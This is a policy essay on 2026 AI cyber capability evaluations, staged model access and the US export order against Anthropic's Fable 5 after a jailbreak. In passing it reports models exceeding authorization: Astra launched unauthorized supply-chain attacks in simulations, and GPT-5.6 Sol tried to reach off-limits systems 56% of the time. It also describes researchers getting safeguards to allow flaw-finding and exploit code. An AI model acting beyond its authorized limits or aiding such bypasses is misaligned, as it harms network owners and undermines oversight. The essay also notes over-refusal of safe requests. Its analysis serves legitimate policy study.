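GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Some of these differences could easily be due to chance because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate of at least 78% at the same confidence level, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

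Besides running known tools, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. Switching the safeguards off is the right way to find out what a model can do, but a company can't use the result to judge how likely a member of the public is to break in with the ordinary version. The lack of defenders matters more for real attacks, because an alert security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour run, although many small organizations have no such team.

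The setup error is harder to assess. The models did not show that they could have obtained the extra access themselves. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error can't explain why Sol failed every time while its successors always succeeded.

### What AISI can do with a result

AISI is a research organization within a British government department, according to the page for its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It can publish findings but can't make OpenAI delay or restrict a model. Its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, so either company could stop giving it early access.

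AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, starting on 10 November. The following week, OpenAI launched the model, which it had rated Critical. AISI published its results on 1 December. They supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models, so outside confirmation of GPT-6 Astra's rating came three months after its public release. The NCSC responded with advice for organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

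Published evaluations still help outsiders check a company's account of its own model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized limits. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, without safeguards blocking anything, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. On 28 September, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a summary in *Updates on AISI's work* that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ, but customers who had read only OpenAI's figures would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

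AISI's April evaluation gives scores, token budgets, numbers of attempts and average progress, but not the prompts or the sequence of actions in the successful runs. In 2011, the American biosecurity board similarly wanted the bird flu papers published with their conclusions but without their methods. Withholding the method is easier here because people defending a real network don't need the model's exact route through a fictional one. But without these details, other researchers can't easily check whether better prompts or tools would have changed the score.

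### How long the head start lasts

Supporters of staged access want vendors to have time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model, and there is some evidence that vendors use that time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Some of this work would have happened without Glasswing or Daybreak, since defenders can also use public models, so the figures can't show how much early access contributed.

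Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. If so, releasing a model to everyone on the same day would favour attackers, and defenders need a head start just to keep up.

Staged access is also more practical than the selective sharing that failed for bird flu. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor each user and withdraw access later, whereas a laboratory that received the full text of Fouchier's paper could have gone on copying it indefinitely.

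But competitors can end an exclusive head start quickly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. AISI had already found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable within weeks of the Mythos announcement, The Decoder reported. AISI concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The head start lasts only if every rival with a comparable model also restricts it, as OpenAI later did with Astra.

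Open-weight models limit how much time restricted access can give defenders, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. In a comparison listed among its updates, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an equivalent open model between early August and early November 2026. Glasswing's first partners would have had four to seven months to prepare, and those invited in June only two to five. The estimate is rough because AISI's comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps of spring 2026, but organizations that wait for a later round would have less time to prepare whatever the lag.

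The attacks that followed were more ordinary than the debate over Mythos might suggest, and exploited no new weaknesses. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

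Restricting the strongest model does little against an attacker who uses a weaker one to exploit a flaw that already has a patch. The restriction may still have prevented worse attacks on unknown flaws, but nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. It also gives defenders a head start, whose value depends on how quickly they install fixes, the slowest step. If a vendor uses Mythos Preview to find hundreds of flaws, its customers have that many more fixes to install.

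### Favouritism and commercial motives

A developer that chooses which defenders get early access also chooses which companies benefit. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access could help them against smaller competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Mythos Preview to participants through their own cloud services, so they are sales channels as well as partners. Anthropic would reply that these companies run or protect much of the world's software, and that starting with them protects the most people. That justifies including Microsoft but doesn't explain how Anthropic chose among security companies, and Anthropic has not described any way for those it turned down to appeal.

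On the day OpenAI released Astra, it added $1 billion in credits to its programme, which water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks were to spend within six months. This extended support to some of the smaller organizations that Glasswing had missed, but OpenAI gave priority to American ones, even though a water company in Kenya uses much of the same industrial software as an American one and faces the same attackers.

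Both companies also had a reason to impress investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that each was preparing to sell shares to the public. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can advertise how powerful it is, and a vetted-access programme ties important customers to the developer. But OpenAI also paused training and accepted that its safeguards would annoy paying users, which makes it less likely that publicity was its only motive.

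The pressure to loosen restrictions later may be the bigger problem. On 1 September, the day OpenAI announced its limits on Astra, Anthropic released updated models whose safeguards would interrupt some users' cybersecurity work about 60% less often. Customers had complained about refusals, and they may well have been right, since closed models in the CyberDualEval study refused more than a quarter of safe requests. Outsiders can't tell from the 60% figure how many of the interruptions removed were mistakes and how many had stopped something harmful. A developer could address this by publishing how often its safeguards blocked safe requests and missed harmful ones, before and after the change.

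### Calls to arm defenders

Governments accepted that defenders needed to hurry, but mostly responded with advice. On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The six, including the NSA's cybersecurity director, warned business leaders that AI will transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

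The agencies told organizations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this advice was new, but it fits the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn, which exploited known weaknesses. They also urged defenders to use AI to find flaws and respond to incidents, but did not discuss who should get the strongest models or what developers owe the organizations they leave out. Ten days earlier, the US government had used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so developers were not making every decision about access.

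In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar warning. They asked every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and asked governments to pay for cyber defence and share intelligence about threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. Many of the signatories sell cloud or security services and would profit from such spending. The warning could still be right, and by then hackers had attacked US water systems with what appeared to be an AI-generated program.

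The letter also asked leading AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents, along with money, training and practical help, especially for operators of critical infrastructure. This is much narrower than Glasswing, which provides access beforehand. A water utility that first gets a model during an attack has to learn to use it while trying to keep the water running. The signatories set no deadlines and committed no money, so a utility that asked for help and got none would have had no specific commitment to hold them to.

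## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. This was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model. It issued the order days after researchers at another company got past Fable 5's safeguards in a test.

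### From a test result to an order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June, Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers for thousands of hours before the launch to attack Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had said it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

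Amazon's researchers soon got Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack, although its safeguards should have blocked such work.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, much as a researcher tells a vendor about a flaw. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe how the news then reached the government. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking ability of other developers' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that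 evening and the next morning.

There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

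At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

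### Earlier disputes with the government

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept the models out of Pentagon work. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that designation, and it challenged the designation in court.

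Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about who should get Mythos Preview, but then worsened again. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls. The government was therefore already considering such an order when it learned of the jailbreak, which may explain how it issued one in a day.

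It is also unclear whether officials had agreed to the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials complained that Anthropic had released it without explicit approval, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review of new models, so Anthropic was not legally required to wait for approval.

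### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI lead, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

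Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. It added that all eight models Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration attack.

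Outsiders could check very little of this. Amazon's report was not public, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence. Anthropic did show the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She is well qualified to judge it, but Anthropic chose her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used code with published flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves. In her view, they had asked for ordinary defensive work, and removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

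More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is stronger evidence about defenders' needs than about what this jailbreak could do.

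Anthropic's comparison with other models supports its claim that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. But the tasks were easy enough for Haiku 4.5, so they couldn't show whether the technique would unlock harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on those harder tasks and compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic, which probably knows the safeguards better than anyone, says the technique gave access to just one borderline behaviour, but it didn't publish that comparison. Sacks published no evidence that the technique went further.

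Part of the disagreement may have been about terminology. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that they centred on Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The experts in CyberDualEval found proofs of concept hard to grade. An official could in good faith see one as a step towards a weapon when a defender sees it as a routine test.

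The government did have technical staff able to examine the question. During the negotiations, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's original safeguards and a new version. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it came after the order.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so they had little need to jailbreak Fable 5. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That would be a much better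 reason to restrict Mythos 5, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and didn't sue. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

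Frenkel and Swanson report that Lutnick wrote in the final letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

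Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. It admits that the filter interrupts more harmless programming work. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, the filter made Fable 5 less useful to defenders for very little extra safety, but if it was as dangerous as Sacks said, a filter aimed at one technique may not stop others. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that delay defenders while attackers carry on.

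Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it began drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How much can a user do with the jailbreak that existing tools don't already allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn the result into an attack?
- How easily can other people get hold of the technique?

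On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question. Moussouris describes a process with several manual steps, which suggests a low score on the third. The second is harder to answer because the published evidence covers few tasks. The scale could still have given the two sides something specific to argue about on 12 June if someone other than the developer had done the scoring.

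Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out that he set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented a customer suing over the order, but its criticism is easy to check against the terms.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

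The Commerce Department can require an export licence only for items it has the power to control. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit this definition best. A Biden administration rule added model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this new and notes that Lutnick didn't identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary.

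When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question and get an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers that run it. This hardly fits the most familiar kind of export, which is sending something out of the country.

An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled designs to a Russian colleague has exported them to Russia. US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses don't count as foreign, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

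The deemed-export rule could plausibly cover foreign employees at Anthropic who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

How the law applies to ordinary users depends on the meaning of "release". *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* defines it as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing these on in speech or writing. Someone chatting with Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

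Commerce could reply that access would eventually transfer the technology, because a foreign laboratory can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why distillation, a laborious way of copying a model, should be treated more strictly.

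Rozenshtein also considers a better argument for Commerce, that some of the answers are controlled technology. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool, that user has received something covered by the rules. This would justify controlling only those answers, but Lutnick's letter also barred a Canadian lawyer from using Fable 5 to check a contract. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the factual question in dispute from the start.

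### How Commerce avoided public rulemaking

Commerce had used is-informed letters before, mostly to tell makers of chips and chip-making equipment that they needed a licence for certain sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. One rule that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in specified countries, including China and Russia, but his letter applied to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of allied countries. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

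Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and people affected by their decisions can challenge them in court. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from both requirements. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, found a similar exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary and called for its repeal. Congress still included one in the 2018 act. A court can generally still hear a claim that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution.

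The 2018 act also sets its own procedures. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the act requires for identifying emerging technologies. If those requirements applied, the general exemption wouldn't excuse Commerce from them. The members also asked who had evaluated the models, and whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard.

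House members asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, about the order at a hearing on 14 July. In his written statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for a 147% increase in enforcement funding and didn't mention Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told the hearing no interagency review had taken place and none was required. BIS can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter without other departments' approval, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for the licence itself. In the equities process, by comparison, a board of ten departments and agencies considers each software flaw.

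Kessler said the order reflected an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI handled such assessments. If CAISI did assess Fable 5 before 12 June, its findings would be the most important missing evidence in the case. Kessler also presented the order as a step towards objective standards for the whole government, and said he expected public, industry-wide rules (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

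No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The Dutch dispute over Fouchier's bird flu paper also ended without a ruling on the main question.

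### Encryption code and intrusion software

In the 1990s, American judges came closest to settling how export licences and free speech fit together. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. The next year a federal district court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system restrained it unlawfully. A federal appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants who were refused a licence couldn't go to court.

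That judgment never became binding. The appeal court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing didn't take place. Later that year, another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

The June order had the faults that the judges criticized in 1999. It applied until further notice, without published criteria for lifting it, and the export rules gave Anthropic no hearing before it took effect. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But Bernstein wanted to publish code for other people to read, whereas Anthropic keeps its model's code secret and sells access to the model. Users never receive the code, which weakens both Commerce's claim that they receive an export and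 the value of *Bernstein* as a precedent for Anthropic. A customer would do better to claim a right to receive the model's answers. Legion made a related argument, that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's rule on intrusion software shows how broad wording can hurt defenders. In 2013 the member countries agreed to control technology connected with such software, but the text also covered much of what researchers send each other when they report flaws or respond to attacks. Commerce published a draft American version in 2015 and asked for comments. After security companies and researchers explained the problem, the government didn't put the draft into force and went back to negotiate with the other members, with help from experts including Moussouris. Those negotiations led to the 2017 exemption for vulnerability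 disclosure.

The Wassenaar rule took four years to correct, compared with 18 days for the June order. But public comment kept the American draft of that rule from restricting researchers, while the June order cut defenders off within hours. The Wassenaar negotiations also produced a written exemption that any researcher can rely on, whereas Lutnick's letters settled matters only for Anthropic.

### The case for the order and the case against it

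Anthropic had given the government a reason to worry. It released Fable 5 a week after saying that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Amazon got past Fable's safeguards within days. Anthropic says it had made the safeguards much stronger, but officials could reasonably doubt whether it had solved the problem so quickly.

They could also argue that they had no time for an ordinary rulemaking, which takes months. Hoefer notes that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) adds that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

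The charge that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is weaker. The new filter was ready only after more than two weeks of negotiations and testing, so Anthropic could not have trained it in 90 minutes. Even Project Zero's shortest deadline gives vendors a week. In practice the government was asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. That was a fairer request than it would be for ordinary software, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall a program from its customers' computers. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access. If officials really did spend hours asking for a pause, Anthropic made a serious mistake by refusing.

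Even so, a ban based on nationality was a poor remedy for a jailbreak. The order barred a security researcher in London from using Fable 5, but not an American criminal. It stopped everyone from exploiting the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. Commerce used export law because it had no law written for withdrawing an unsafe model. Amodei had proposed such a power two days earlier.

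The government also never published the standard it was applying. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same tasks matters only under the first approach. An administration official told Axios that other models fell below the bar set by Mythos and that anything at or above it would have to go through the administration. But Fable 5's underlying model was the same when the controls ended as when they began. Its filter and Anthropic's promises had changed, so the government must have been judging those at least in part, and it didn't say how strong a filter had to be. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that no developer could meet a standard of perfect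 resistance to jailbreaks.

Because there was no standard, people suspected the order was retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed it and wrote that events kept showing the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The Commerce Department did not restrict comparable OpenAI models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports export controls on AI in some circumstances, asked whether national security was the real motive.

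Some evidence also suggests that the order wasn't retaliation. Amazon, which raised the alarm, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The NSA had its own worries about who was getting Mythos, and Lutnick lifted the order fairly quickly. The public evidence doesn't establish what officials intended. Commerce could more easily have shown that it was treating Anthropic like any other company if it had published its criteria and given Anthropic a hearing.

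The order most clearly harmed defenders, especially those abroad. They could still use Anthropic's other models, but Hendrix (2026) reports in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

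In September, Lutnick told Axios that he now trusted Anthropic, saying "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, suggests that a company may get a faster and better result by cooperating than by suing. That is probably good advice for a company losing customers every day, but it means the companies most likely to win a case have little reason to bring one. Kessler told the House in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

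## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished US framework for new models

President Trump set out that voluntary path in an executive order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Developers can show the government a powerful new model before they release it, and officials can test it and help choose its first users. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump postponed a White House ceremony less than two weeks before signing the order because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of the review in June and July, before officials had finished writing the rules.

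### What the order provides

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide how well a model must do on them to count as covered. Because the tests concern only cyber capabilities, a model dangerous mainly in biology would apparently fall outside the order.

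| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps write the tests and the framework; its director makes the "determination" about covered models |
| Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Write the tests and the framework with the NSA |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the tests, the framework and the NSA director's determination |
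| Commerce Department, through its standards institute, NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework, but is not on the list of advisers for the determination |
| CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST | None mentioned |

The wording leaves open whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides which models meet it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks the director does both.

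The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" to get the model early. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports generally described them as coming before public release. The text doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so a developer that used the whole process could wait much longer than a month to sell to the public.

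The NSA spies as well as defends, so it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. Under the order, the framework will set what officials may do with a model during the 30 days. The order doesn't mention the equities process, which should apply if an agency uses a borrowed model to find a new flaw. The framework is also supposed to contain nondisclosure terms, and the equities charter has an exception for flaws that agencies get under nondisclosure agreements. Whether an agency could use that exception to withhold a flaw from the software's vendor depends on the framework's wording, which is unpublished.

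Other parts of the order are defensive. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's Project Glasswing mostly left out these kinds of organizations.

Section 3(c) of the order contains a disclaimer that officials have cited ever since: nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the disclaimer didn't prevent Commerce from using export law against Anthropic. A final clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought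 officials were breaking the promise in section 3(c) couldn't sue under the order.

### CAISI loses its public role

CAISI had more experience testing models than any other civilian office in the US government. On 5 May it announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A person familiar with the matter said in Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI then had to take down the announcement while the White House worked on the order.

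A week after Trump signed it, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the science adviser about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible, noting that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

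CAISI continued testing. It examined Fable 5's safeguards during Anthropic's negotiations in June, and then GPT-5.6. If the reports about publication were right, the main change was that outsiders could no longer check the civilian testers' work.

### How the government handled GPT-5.6

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and described what the models could do. It had intended to release them to everyone, but on 26 June it announced a limited preview for a small group of partners at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The company said it had agreed because this seemed the quickest way to a general release.

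OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report a stricter arrangement in which the government had to clear customers before they got access. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, also describes case-by-case approval and adds that the criteria were unclear.

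The same article gives the best available account of the government's reasons. The offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser had raised concerns, and the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models. These reasons support some delay, but they don't explain why this model in particular needed one.

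OpenAI concluded from its own tests that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not reach the company's Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. But on ExploitBench, it did about as well as Mythos Preview while writing a third as much text. Since an administration official had named Mythos as the bar for government review, this result may have mattered more to the government than OpenAI's threshold.

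OpenAI had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. After what happened to Fable 5, officials had reason to check the resulting safeguards themselves.

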